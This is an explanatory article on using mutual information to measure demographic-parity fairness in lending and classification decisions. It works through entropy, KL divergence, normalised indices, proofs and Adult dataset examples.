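# Mutual information as a measure of group fairness

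## Group fairness and the idea of statistical independence

Group fairness is a family of statistical criteria for judging decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Each criterion compares groups, usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, and requires some rate or distribution to be the same in all of them. Most research on these criteria concerns decisions that a machine-learning model makes or informs, but the definitions also apply to decisions people make without a model. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how far a set of decisions is from meeting such a criterion. Understanding this measure requires some basic terms from probability and the idea of statistical independence.

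### Decisions, groups and probabilities

The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not depend. The features, X, are everything else the decision-maker knows about a person, such as their job, address and credit history. A model turns the features into a score, S, such as the estimated chance that the person will repay a loan. A cut-off then turns the score into a decision, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

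The hat marks the decision as a guess at the recorded outcome Y, such as whether the borrower repaid or whether the police arrested the defendant again. The record may be wrong in ways that differ by group. For instance, police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason why US crime data are biased against Black citizens.

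Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups, a and b.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Group b | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

This table gives three kinds of probability. A joint probability is the chance of two things together, such as P(Ŷ = 1, A = a) = 300/1,000 = 0.30. A marginal probability is the chance of one thing regardless of the other, such as P(Ŷ = 1) = 0.42 or P(A = a) = 0.60. It is named after the table's margins, where the totals appear. A conditional probability is a rate within a group, written with a bar that means "given". The approval rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = 300/600 = 0.50 for group a and 120/400 = 0.30 for group b. The difference between the two approval rates, here 0.20, is the parity gap.

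Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Every joint probability in the table would then equal the product of its two marginals. For approved members of group a, that product is 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.252, but the actual joint probability is 0.30. If the lender had made the same 420 approvals independently of group, 252 would have gone to group a and 168 to group b, so group b is 48 approvals short. Mutual information compares joint probabilities with products of marginals in every cell.

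### Three criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) reduces them to three basic ones, each a statement about independence.

Independence, also known as demographic parity, is the demand that the decision have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = b), for every decision ŷ and every pair of groups.

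The lender would satisfy statistical independence by approving 42% of each group. A looser criterion uses the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) describe the "80 percent rule" in US disparate-impact law as requiring each group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender approves 30% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 60%, so it does not meet the rule.

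Separation, or equalized odds, applies the same demand only among people with the same recorded outcome:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = b).

The lender would satisfy it by approving, in both groups alike, 70% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

Sufficiency, or predictive parity, swaps the decision and the outcome. Among people with the same prediction, the outcome should not depend on the group:

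P(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b).

A lender satisfies sufficiency if, for example, 84% of approved applicants repay in both group a and group b, and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is also the same in both groups.

A lender can meet one of these demands and fail the other two. Suppose we knew who would repay, including among the people the lender turned away, and that there were 360 such people in group a and 80 in group b. If the lender approves 70% of repayers and 20% of the others in each group, it makes 252 + 48 = 300 approvals in group a and 56 + 64 = 120 in group b, which matches the table above. Separation holds, but independence fails because the groups' approval rates differ by 0.20. Sufficiency also fails, since 84% of approved applicants repay in group a (252 of 300) and only 47% in group b (56 of 120).

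According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, much of the literature was set off by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which violates separation. The tool's defenders argued that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which satisfies sufficiency. Both claims could be true at once, and when groups differ in their recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both criteria. Some scholars also conclude that no formula of this sort settles what is fair.

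Unconditional mutual information between Ŷ and A measures departure from independence, so objections to independence also apply to it. Pessach and Shmueli point out that a perfectly accurate classifier fails the criterion whenever the groups' true rates differ. *Classification* raises another objection with the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies independence, but the carelessly chosen hires then do worse on the job, which gives their group a bad track record.

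### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

An obvious remedy is to hide A from the model, an approach that goes by the name "fairness through unawareness". What it secures is that the decision depends on the features alone: two people with the same X have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. A group's approval rate, however, is an average over the features its members have,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | A = a).

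Deletion makes the first factor the same for everybody but doesn't change the second, so if the groups differ in their features, their approval rates will usually differ too.

Researchers have most often shown this on the Adult data set, and several later results in this field also come from it. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey by Fabris and colleagues. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey of 1994. Adult has 48,842 rows, apparently one per person, and 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Women make up about a third of the records.

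The raw gap between the sexes in high-income rates is large. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) uses a subset of 16,281 records, in which about 30% of men and 11% of women are in the high-income class, a gap of 0.19. Ceccon and colleagues give 31.25% and 11.36%, a gap of 0.20.

Kamishima and colleagues cite a result of Calders and Verwer (2010), who trained a naive Bayes classifier on these records. This model treats the features as unrelated within each class. The gap widened to 0.34 in its predictions. Without sex among the inputs, the gap was still 0.28, well above the one in the data. Kamishima and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves and added logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features.

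| Gap in predicted high income, men minus women | Sex included | Sex removed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Calders and Verwer | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Naive Bayes, Kamishima and colleagues | 0.332 | 0.267 |
| Logistic regression, Kamishima and colleagues | 0.189 | 0.184 |

Kamishima and colleagues attribute the wider gap mainly to a general tendency of classifiers to discard rare patterns, since high-earning women are rare in these data. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the gap in their own logistic regression is no wider than the original. The finding that deleting sex from the data fails to remove the gap is better supported. Deletion reduced an inflated gap by about 0.06 in one model and barely changed the gap in the other.

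Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, using the ratio of the two rates. In the data, women's high-income rate is 0.36 times men's. All four kinds of model they trained, including logistic regression, lowered this ratio. Retraining three of them without sex as an input left both the ratio and the accuracy almost unchanged. Training on equal numbers of men and women also made little difference. Logistic regression kept the difference between the rates steady in one study and lowered their ratio in the other, but these results need not conflict. If rates of 30% and 11% fall to 25% and 6%, the difference stays at 19 percentage points while the ratio falls from 0.37 to 0.24.

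Kamishima and colleagues call the persistence of the gap a red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on a map around neighbourhoods where many members of minorities lived. A lender who refuses loans by address can discriminate by race without asking about it. Features that stand in for A in this way are called proxies. Some proxies in Adult are blatant, and Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, singles out the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Removing that column would not fully solve the problem, because a model can also combine weak proxies. A visit to one particular website is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but *Classification* describes how a model can use the many such hints in a whole browsing history to make an accurate guess. Deleting the attribute also creates a practical problem, because a firm that keeps no record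 of it can neither measure the disparity properly nor correct it, as Charpentier (2022) observes in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*.

Every result that uses Adult has two limitations. Nobody gains or loses anything from these predictions, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived. The $50,000 threshold is also an odd choice. It was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 and the 89th percentile among women, so nearly all the women fall below it. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, the parity gap and the accuracy a model lost by closing it both changed substantially. The loss was much larger near $25,000 than near $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used the data set by 2021, nearly always with the original threshold.

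### From a difference of rates to a measure of dependence

The parity gap works well for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. It is zero exactly when the decision is independent of group membership, and it is easy to interpret. Problems arise when there are more than two groups or more than two possible decisions.

One can always combine several attributes into one, so two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, with 45 pairwise gaps between them. Reporting only the largest gap omits the other 44, and the largest may well involve the smallest group, whose rates are least certain. A similar difficulty arises when there are more than two possible decisions. If a lender can approve an application, refuse it or send it to a loan officer, two groups with identical approval rates can still have different refusal rates.

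Scores are even harder to compare across groups, because each group has a distribution of scores rather than a single approval rate. Charpentier distinguishes a weak form of demographic parity, which requires equal averages, from a strong form, which requires equal distributions. The weak form can hide large differences. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.5, while half of group b scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 0.6 the lender approves nobody in group a and half of group b, and with a cut-off of 0.4 it approves everyone in group a and half of group b. The parity gap is 50 percentage points in both cases, but in opposite directions. If the score is independent of A, using the same cut-off for both groups always gives decisions that are also independent of A, which is a good reason to test the score rather than a single decision based on it.

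Mutual information is a single quantity that covers any number of groups and decisions, extends to scores, and is zero only under independence. *Classification* gives zero mutual information as another way of stating the independence criterion. Kamishima and colleagues used mutual information in 2012, both to measure unfairness and as a penalty in training. Unlike the parity gap, it does not show which group is worse off, since swapping the approval rates of two equally large groups leaves it unchanged.

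The usefulness of mutual information as a fairness measure depends on what its values mean, what a value at or near zero guarantees, and how well anyone can estimate it from a limited number of records. A value of 0.03, for example, has no obvious translation into a number of refused loans. A value close to zero may guarantee much less than zero does. In a simulation by Sharma, a rare feature value occurred in 1% of records, and more than 90% of the people with that value belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The mutual information between feature and group was 0.014 nats, or 0.020 bits (the two usual units), low enough that a reviewer could approve the feature. Estimation is difficult because even perfectly independent decisions will rarely look perfectly independent in a sample.

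## Two equal definitions of mutual information

Mutual information has two standard definitions, which always give the same number. One compares the actual table of decisions by group with the table we would expect if decisions were independent of group. The other measures how much our uncertainty about a person's group falls, on average, when we learn the decision.

Mutual information comes from the theory of communication, where it measures how much of a message gets through a noisy telegraph or telephone line. Robert Fano later coined its present name. In a fairness audit, group membership replaces the message and the decision replaces the received signal. An engineer tries to make mutual information as large as possible, whereas a lender who wants to satisfy the independence criterion needs it to be zero.

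### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity that we have not yet observed. The formula comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For the sensitive attribute it is

H(A) = −Σₐ P(a) log P(a).

The term −log P(a) is zero for a group that includes everybody and grows as the group gets rarer, so one can think of it as the surprise of meeting a member of group a. Entropy is the average surprise. It is zero if everyone belongs to the same group, and for a given number of groups it is highest when they are equally large. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat equals 1.443 bits. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit. If one group is twice as large as the other, the entropy is 0.918 bits, because someone's group is then a little easier to guess.

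Shannon showed that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets three requirements. Entropy must vary continuously with the probabilities. It must grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. And if someone makes a choice in two stages, the entropy of the whole choice must equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. But he attached little weight to this theorem and believed the real justification of the definition lay in its consequences.

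Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about A when we know the decision:

H(A|Ŷ) = −Σ P(ŷ, a) log P(a|ŷ),

where the sum runs over every combination of decision and group. In practice, one takes the entropy of A among approved applicants, then among refused applicants, and averages the two in proportion to their numbers. Shannon proved that this average is never larger than H(A), and that the two are equal only if Ŷ and A are independent.

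The other definition needs a way of comparing two distributions. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended Shannon's definition of information to probability distributions in general, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence bears their names. For distributions P and Q over the same set of values,

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Exchanging P and Q usually changes it, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the Adult data, 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. The divergence of the men's distribution from the women's is 0.192 bits, and the divergence of the women's from the men's is 0.149 bits. KL divergence is infinite when some value is possible under P but impossible under Q.

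### From one definition to the other

The first definition of mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of Ŷ and A from the product of their margins:

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) log [P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) P(a))].

To reach the second definition, write the joint probability as P(ŷ, a) = P(ŷ) P(a|ŷ). The factor P(ŷ) cancels, which leaves

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) log [P(a|ŷ) / P(a)].

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

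I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) log P(a|ŷ) − Σ P(ŷ, a) log P(a).

The first sum is −H(A|Ŷ), by definition. In the second, log P(a) does not depend on ŷ, and adding P(ŷ, a) over all decisions gives P(a). The second sum is therefore Σₐ P(a) log P(a), or −H(A). Subtracting it gives

I(Ŷ;A) = H(A) − H(A|Ŷ).

Nothing in this argument treats Ŷ and A differently. Writing the joint probability as P(a) P(ŷ|a) instead and repeating the steps gives

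I(Ŷ;A) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|A).

A third version comes from splitting the original logarithm into all three of its parts, log P(ŷ, a) − log P(ŷ) − log P(a), and averaging each one:

I(Ŷ;A) = H(A) + H(Ŷ) − H(A,Ŷ).

Here H(A,Ŷ) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the pair.

Shannon gave all three entropy formulas for a noisy channel and interpreted each. The first is the information sent, minus what remains uncertain about it at the receiving end. The second is the information received, minus the part due to noise, which for a lender is the variation in decisions within each group. The third is the information common to both ends. Some fairness papers start from this third formula. *CausalPre* (2025), a paper on repairing biased training data, uses it as the definition. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses it to bound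 the difference between mutual information in a training sample and in the population, by bounding the error in each of the three entropies separately.

### The calculation by both routes

Suppose a lender has two equal-sized groups of applicants and approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b. Half of all applicants get a loan, so the product of the marginal probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each combination of group and decision.

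| | Joint probability | Product of margins | Ratio | Joint × log₂ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, approved | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | +0.0789 |
| Group a, refused | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.0644 |
| Group b, approved | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.0644 |
| Group b, refused | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | +0.0789 |

The last column adds up to 0.029 bits, or 0.020 nats.

Under the entropy definition, H(A) is 1 bit because the groups are equal in size. Among approved applicants, 60% belong to group a and 40% to group b, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Among refused applicants the shares are reversed, so the entropy is the same. The average entropy is therefore 0.971 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

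The Adult data are a less symmetrical example. They record incomes rather than decisions, so the calculation gives I(Y;A), the dependence between recorded income and sex. About a third of the people are women, so H(A) is 0.918 bits. High earners are 23.7% of the people, and 84.5% of them are men, so the uncertainty about a high earner's sex is only 0.622 bits. Among everyone else, 61.1% are men and the uncertainty is 0.964 bits, more than the initial 0.918. Learning that someone has a low income makes their sex harder to guess because it brings the odds closer to even. Averaged over everyone, the remaining uncertainty is 0.883 bits. The mutual information is 0.918 − 0.883 = 0.035 bits, or 0.024 nats.

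### What the divergence form means for fairness

The divergence form compares the actual world with an imaginary one in which the lender makes the same number of approvals but ignores group. A lender that ignores group could approve 10% of everybody, or 90%, but the actual approval rate is a natural choice because it gives the imaginary world nearest to the actual one. If Q is any distribution in which decisions and groups are independent, the divergence of the actual distribution from Q is I(Ŷ;A) plus two terms, one for the difference in overall approval rates and one for the difference in group sizes. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when Q is the product of the actual margins.

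This form also describes how well an auditor can tell whether decisions follow the actual joint distribution or ignore group. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures the average evidence per record. At 0.029 bits per record, a single decision is very weak evidence. A hundred decisions contribute 2.9 bits on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 7.5, and a thousand provide overwhelming evidence. A value that looks negligible for one applicant can therefore be easy to detect in a large set of records. This calculation assumes that the auditor knows both distributions in advance, which real auditors do not.

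### What the entropy form means for fairness

The entropy form measures how much one can learn about people's groups from the decisions about them. One way to make this precise is to imagine a guesser who states a probability for every group for each applicant. The guesser's penalty, called log loss, is −log of the probability given to the correct group. It is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches zero. Stating the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty, and that minimum is the entropy.

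In the 60/40 example, a guesser who knows nothing about an applicant assigns 50% to each group, for a log loss of 1 bit. If the guesser sees that the lender approved the applicant, the best answer is 60% for group a and 40% for group b. The loss is then 0.737 bits when the applicant belongs to group a and 1.322 bits when they belong to group b, or 0.971 bits on average. Seeing the decision therefore reduces the average loss by 0.029 bits per applicant. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the general result that any observation reduces the lowest achievable log loss by the mutual information. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, cite the same property for privacy, where the guesser is an adversary trying to recover private information, but they say they chose mutual information mainly because it is tractable.

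Counting how often the guesser is right can miss dependence that log loss reflects. The count works well enough in the 60/40 example, where seeing the decision raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, but it fails on the Adult figures. Men are the majority among both high earners and everyone else, so a guesser who wants to be right as often as possible always says "man" and gains nothing from knowing a person's income. Log loss still reflects the dependence, because the guesser should be 84.5% sure that a high earner is a man but only 61.1% sure for anyone else. Shannon rejected a similar shortcut for noisy lines, because a receiver who flips a coin gets half the binary symbols right even when the line transmits nothing. In Shannon's example, a line that corrupts 1% of its symbols transmits 0.919 bits per symbol, not 0.99. A lender whose decisions matched group membership for 99% of applicants,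 with equal groups, would have the same mutual information of 0.919 bits.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) gives a more principled reason for using log loss. It requires that processing the data never increase the measured benefit of an observation. The success rate violates this requirement. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% of applicants, and the lender treats the two smaller ones identically. Half of all applicants get a loan, and the largest group makes up 55% of the approved and 35% of the refused. The largest group is the best guess in either case, so seeing the decision does not help. Merging the two smaller groups does not change the lender's decisions, but the merged group becomes the best guess for a refused applicant, and seeing the decision now raises the success rate from 55% to 60%. Mutual information is the same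 before and after the merger. With at least three groups, log loss is the only penalty, up to a constant factor, that always meets the requirement. With two groups, some other penalties also meet it, so the argument is weaker in the case that most fairness studies consider.

If the lender makes each decision Ŷ from the score S alone, the decision cannot contain more information about group A than the score does, so I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(S;A). *On Experiments* recovers this well-known inequality from a more general theorem. The inequality means that an upper limit on the score's dependence on group also applies to decisions made with any cut-off the lender might choose later, as long as the cut-off is the same for everyone.

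### An average over groups

A third way of writing mutual information shows how much each group contributes. Replacing P(ŷ, a) with P(a) P(ŷ|a) in the divergence form and collecting the terms for each group gives

I(Ŷ;A) = Σₐ P(a) · D( P(Ŷ|a) ‖ P(Ŷ) ).

Mutual information equals the average, weighted by group size, of the KL divergence of each group's decisions from the pooled decisions of all groups. It is zero only if every group has the pooled distribution, which is how *MIFair* (2026) derives demographic parity from zero mutual information. Kamishima and colleagues use the same rearrangement to turn mutual information into a training penalty, since it requires only each group's rate and the overall rate.

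In the Adult data, the pooled rate of high incomes is 23.7%. Men's incomes diverge from the pooled distribution by 0.015 bits and women's by 0.076 bits. The men's figure is lower because men make up two thirds of the pool, which draws the pooled rate towards theirs. After weighting by group size, women account for 0.025 of the 0.035 bits of mutual information. An auditor with many groups can use this breakdown to find those with unusual outcomes. It doesn't show whether the outcomes are unusually good or bad, because a small group with very high incomes would also diverge strongly from the pool.

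### Symmetry, causes and losers

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Ŷ;A) = I(A;Ŷ), even though it is defined with an asymmetric divergence. Swapping Ŷ and A turns the rows of the table into columns, but every cell keeps its joint probability and its product of margins, so the sum stays the same. Swapping the joint distribution and the product of margins in the divergence is a different operation, and it does change the result. In the 60/40 example, it gives 0.0294 bits instead of 0.0290. If the lender approved nobody in group b, the reversed divergence would be infinite.

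The divergence in its usual direction is always finite for a table with finitely many groups and decisions, because any combination with a positive joint probability also has positive margins. Kamishima and colleagues rejected KL divergence for another of their indices, which compares a model's predictions with its training data, because the divergence can be infinite. That objection does not apply to their measure of dependence on the sensitive attribute, which is also a KL divergence.

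Mutual information is symmetric, so it contains no information about cause. Suppose one lender looks at each applicant's group and randomly approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b. Another lender never learns the applicant's group and approves all homeowners and nobody else, and homeowners make up 60% of group a and 40% of group b. Both lenders produce the same table and the same 0.029 bits. Kamishima and colleagues call the first lender's practice direct prejudice and the second's indirect prejudice. The same table could also arise if the decision affected A, for example if A were an applicant's neighbourhood and getting a loan allowed some people to move.

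Adding up the terms also hides which group loses. In the separate terms, the ratio for approved members of group b is 0.8, which means there are 20% fewer of them than there would be under independence. Anyone who reports mutual information should therefore report the groups' rates with it.

### Normalised versions

A value in bits is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) divides it by the entropy of the sensitive attribute. The result is the share of the uncertainty about a person's group that disappears when we know their decision or score. It is between 0 and 1. It has no unit, because changing from bits to nats scales the numerator and denominator equally. It is 2.9% for the 60/40 lender and 3.8% for the Adult incomes. A value of 1 means we can work out everyone's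 group from their score, which Steinberg and colleagues regard as maximally unfair under the independence criterion.

Kamishima and colleagues call the mutual information between outcome and sensitive attribute the prejudice index, and measure it in nats. Their normalised prejudice index divides it by the square root of the product of the two entropies:

NPI = I(Y;A) / √(H(Y) H(A)).

The index is the geometric mean of I(Y;A)/H(A) and I(Y;A)/H(Y). The first is the share of the uncertainty about group that knowing the outcome removes, and the second is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that knowing the group removes. For the Adult figures, these shares are 3.8% and 4.5%, so the index is 0.041.

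Both versions have a maximum of 1 in principle, but often cannot reach it. A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of at most 1 bit, while ten equally large groups have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so dividing by H(A) gives at most 0.30, however unfair the lender is. Rare approvals also keep the values low. Suppose a lender with two equal groups approves 5% of all applicants, all of them from group a. No policy with that approval rate could be more unequal, but the mutual information is only 0.052 bits. Dividing by H(A) gives 0.05, and the normalised prejudice index is 0.10. Someone who reads these values as percentages of the worst possible case would conclude that the lender is nearly fair. The normalised index is also undefined if the lender approves everybody, since H(Ŷ) is then zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

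### Continuous scores

A score can take any value in a range, so the sum over decisions becomes an integral, and a probability density p takes the place of the probabilities of individual scores:

I(S;A) = ∫ Σₐ p(s, a) log [p(s, a) / (p(s) P(a))] ds.

The differential entropy of a continuous score, defined by analogy with the discrete formula as h(S) = −∫ p(s) log p(s) ds, can be negative and depends on the scale. Suppose that two groups are equally large, that the scores in group a are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that those in group b are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The differential entropy of the scores is then −0.189 bits overall and −0.5 bits on average within the groups. If the lender multiplies every score by 100, these become 6.455 and 6.144 bits. The difference is 0.311 bits on either scale because, as Shannon pointed out, a change of scale affects both terms equally.

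The form H(A) − H(A|S) avoids this trouble if A is categorical, meaning that it takes values from a fixed list of groups. At any given score, the probabilities of belonging to each group have an ordinary entropy, which cannot be negative. I(S;A) therefore always lies between zero and H(A), however many different scores there are. In the example, the quarter of applicants who score below 0.5 must all belong to group a, so there is no uncertainty about their group. For the other three quarters, the odds are two to one in favour of group b and the uncertainty is 0.918 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.689 bits, and subtracting it from the 1 bit of H(A) again gives 0.311 bits.

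This form also works when the score is only partly continuous. Many models give exactly the same score to large numbers of people, and the resulting distribution has no ordinary density. Computing h(S) − h(S|A) can then mean subtracting one infinity from another. Shannon noted that a difference of entropies can become indeterminate in this way, and that the ratio of joint to product probabilities is the more general definition because, properly interpreted, it always exists.

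Mutual information can be infinite only if the sensitive attribute also has infinitely many possible values, as exact age does. Suppose an insurer sets a price that rises steadily with exact age and depends on nothing else. The price then determines a person's exact age, and specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many bits. If an auditor sorts people into ten age bands with equal numbers in each, the mutual information between price and band is 3.32 bits. With a hundred bands it is 6.64 bits, and it keeps growing as the bands get narrower.

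Random noise makes the value finite again. Kamishima and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome and the sensitive attribute are each the sum of a shared feature and separate noise. If all of these are normally distributed, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, where ρ is the correlation between outcome and attribute. When the noise has the same variance as the feature, ρ is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.21 bits. When the noise has a hundredth of the feature's variance, the mutual information is 2.83 bits, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears.

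## Why zero mutual information means exact independence

Mutual information is never negative, and it equals zero only if the decision and the sensitive attribute are exactly independent. The proof is short and works for any number of groups and decisions.

### The proof

In each cell of a table of decisions by group, let r be the joint probability divided by the product of the margins:

r(ŷ, a) = P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) P(a)).

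For the lender who approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b, r is 1.2 in two cells and 0.8 in the other two. The cells with 0.8 contribute negative terms to mutual information, so it isn't obvious that the total is never negative.

Zero mutual information means exact independence because of Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions. A function is strictly convex if its graph bends upwards everywhere, as the graph of x² does. For a strictly convex function φ, Jensen's inequality says that the average of φ(r) is at least φ of the average r, and that the two are equal only if r never varies. For example, the numbers 1 and 3 have an average of 2, whose square is 4, but their squares, 1 and 9, have an average of 5.

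MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the strictly convex function φ(r) = r log r to prove that no KL divergence is negative. For mutual information, the argument starts from the fact that P(ŷ, a) = P(ŷ) P(a) r, so

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(ŷ) P(a) · r log r.

This is an average of φ(r) in which each cell has the weight it would have under independence. With the same weights, the average of r itself is Σ P(ŷ) P(a) r = Σ P(ŷ, a) = 1. Jensen's inequality therefore gives

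I(Ŷ;A) ≥ 1 · log 1 = 0.

The two sides are equal only if r is the same in every cell. Since r averages 1, it must then be 1 everywhere, so every joint probability equals the product of its marginal probabilities. In the 60/40 example, r log₂ r is 0.316 where r is 1.2 and −0.258 where r is 0.8. The average is the mutual information, 0.029 bits.

### What zero guarantees

Dividing P(ŷ, a) = P(ŷ) P(a) by P(a) gives

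P(ŷ | a) = P(ŷ), for every decision ŷ and every group a.

Every group then has the pooled distribution of decisions, so all groups have the same distribution, which is demographic parity. The steps also work in reverse, so demographic parity implies zero mutual information. *InfoFair* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this equivalence as a lemma and builds a training method on it.

Zero mutual information guarantees that groups have equal rates of every decision, not just approvals. Suppose a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a loan officer. It approves 50% of each of two equally sized groups, but refuses 30% and refers 20% in group a, and refuses 20% and refers 30% in group b. The parity gap in approvals is zero, but the mutual information is 0.0145 bits. The mutual information is zero only if the lender also equalises the refusal and referral rates.

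Even if only one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with a different approval rate, mutual information is above zero, although perhaps only slightly.

### Why zero correlation is weaker

Correlation measures how closely two numerical quantities follow a straight line. If we code two groups as 0 and 1, the correlation between score and group is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average score.

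For a yes-or-no decision, the average is the approval rate, and two groups with the same approval rate have the same distribution of decisions. Zero correlation is therefore as strict as zero mutual information. For a score with more than two possible values, zero correlation is weaker, as Charpentier notes. For example, if everyone in group a scores 0.5, while half of group b scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, the correlation is zero, but anyone who sees a person's score can tell which group they belong to. If the groups are equally large, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest value possible.

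For a more realistic example, suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped test scores that average 50 points in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 in group a and 20 in group b. The table shows what happens if a company selects everyone above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Selected in group a | Selected in group b | I(Ŷ;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.045 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
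| 70 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.045 |

At a cut-off of 50, the decisions are independent of group, even though the scores are not. A company that tested only those decisions would find no difference between the groups. If it later raised the cut-off to 70, it would select members of group b at seven times the rate of group a.

Charpentier describes a stricter version of correlation called maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation one can obtain by transforming each quantity with any function. Alfréd Rényi proved in 1959 that it is zero only under independence, as is true of mutual information. In the example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the squared distance from 0.5 is zero for everyone in group a and 0.09 for everyone in group b, so this transformed score correlates perfectly with group. However, computing maximal correlation requires a search over functions.

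### The data-processing inequality

Some methods for fair machine learning replace a person's features with a representation, Z, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from the features. The aim is for Z to keep useful information but reveal little about A. Another model, or another company, then makes decisions from Z. The inequality that limits decisions made from a score, known as the data-processing inequality, applies to Z as well:

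I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

The proof uses the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ;A|Z), which is the mutual information between decision and group among people with the same value of Z, averaged over all values of Z. It cannot be negative because it averages quantities that cannot be negative.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, works out how much Z and Ŷ together reveal about A, and splits the total in two ways. If we learn Z first and Ŷ second, the reduction in uncertainty is

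H(A) − H(A|Z,Ŷ) = [H(A) − H(A|Z)] + [H(A|Z) − H(A|Z,Ŷ)] = I(Z;A) + I(Ŷ;A|Z).

This way of splitting information into successive steps is called the chain rule. If we learn Ŷ first, the same total is I(Ŷ;A) + I(Z;A|Ŷ).

Now suppose the lender decides from Z alone, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. People with the same Z then have the same chance of approval whatever their group, so I(Ŷ;A|Z) is zero. Setting the two totals equal gives

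I(Ŷ;A) + I(Z;A|Ŷ) = I(Z;A).

Neither term on the left can be negative, so I(Ŷ;A) is at most I(Z;A). The difference, I(Z;A|Ŷ), is the information Z still provides about a person's group once we know the decision.

If a prediction Ŷ is computed only from a representation Z, and I(Z;A) is zero, then I(Ŷ;A) is also zero. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that any algorithm whose only input is such a representation satisfies demographic parity, so the person who prepares the data doesn't need to know what the algorithm is for. Deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough, because the groups' other features still differ, whereas Z has the same distribution in every group.

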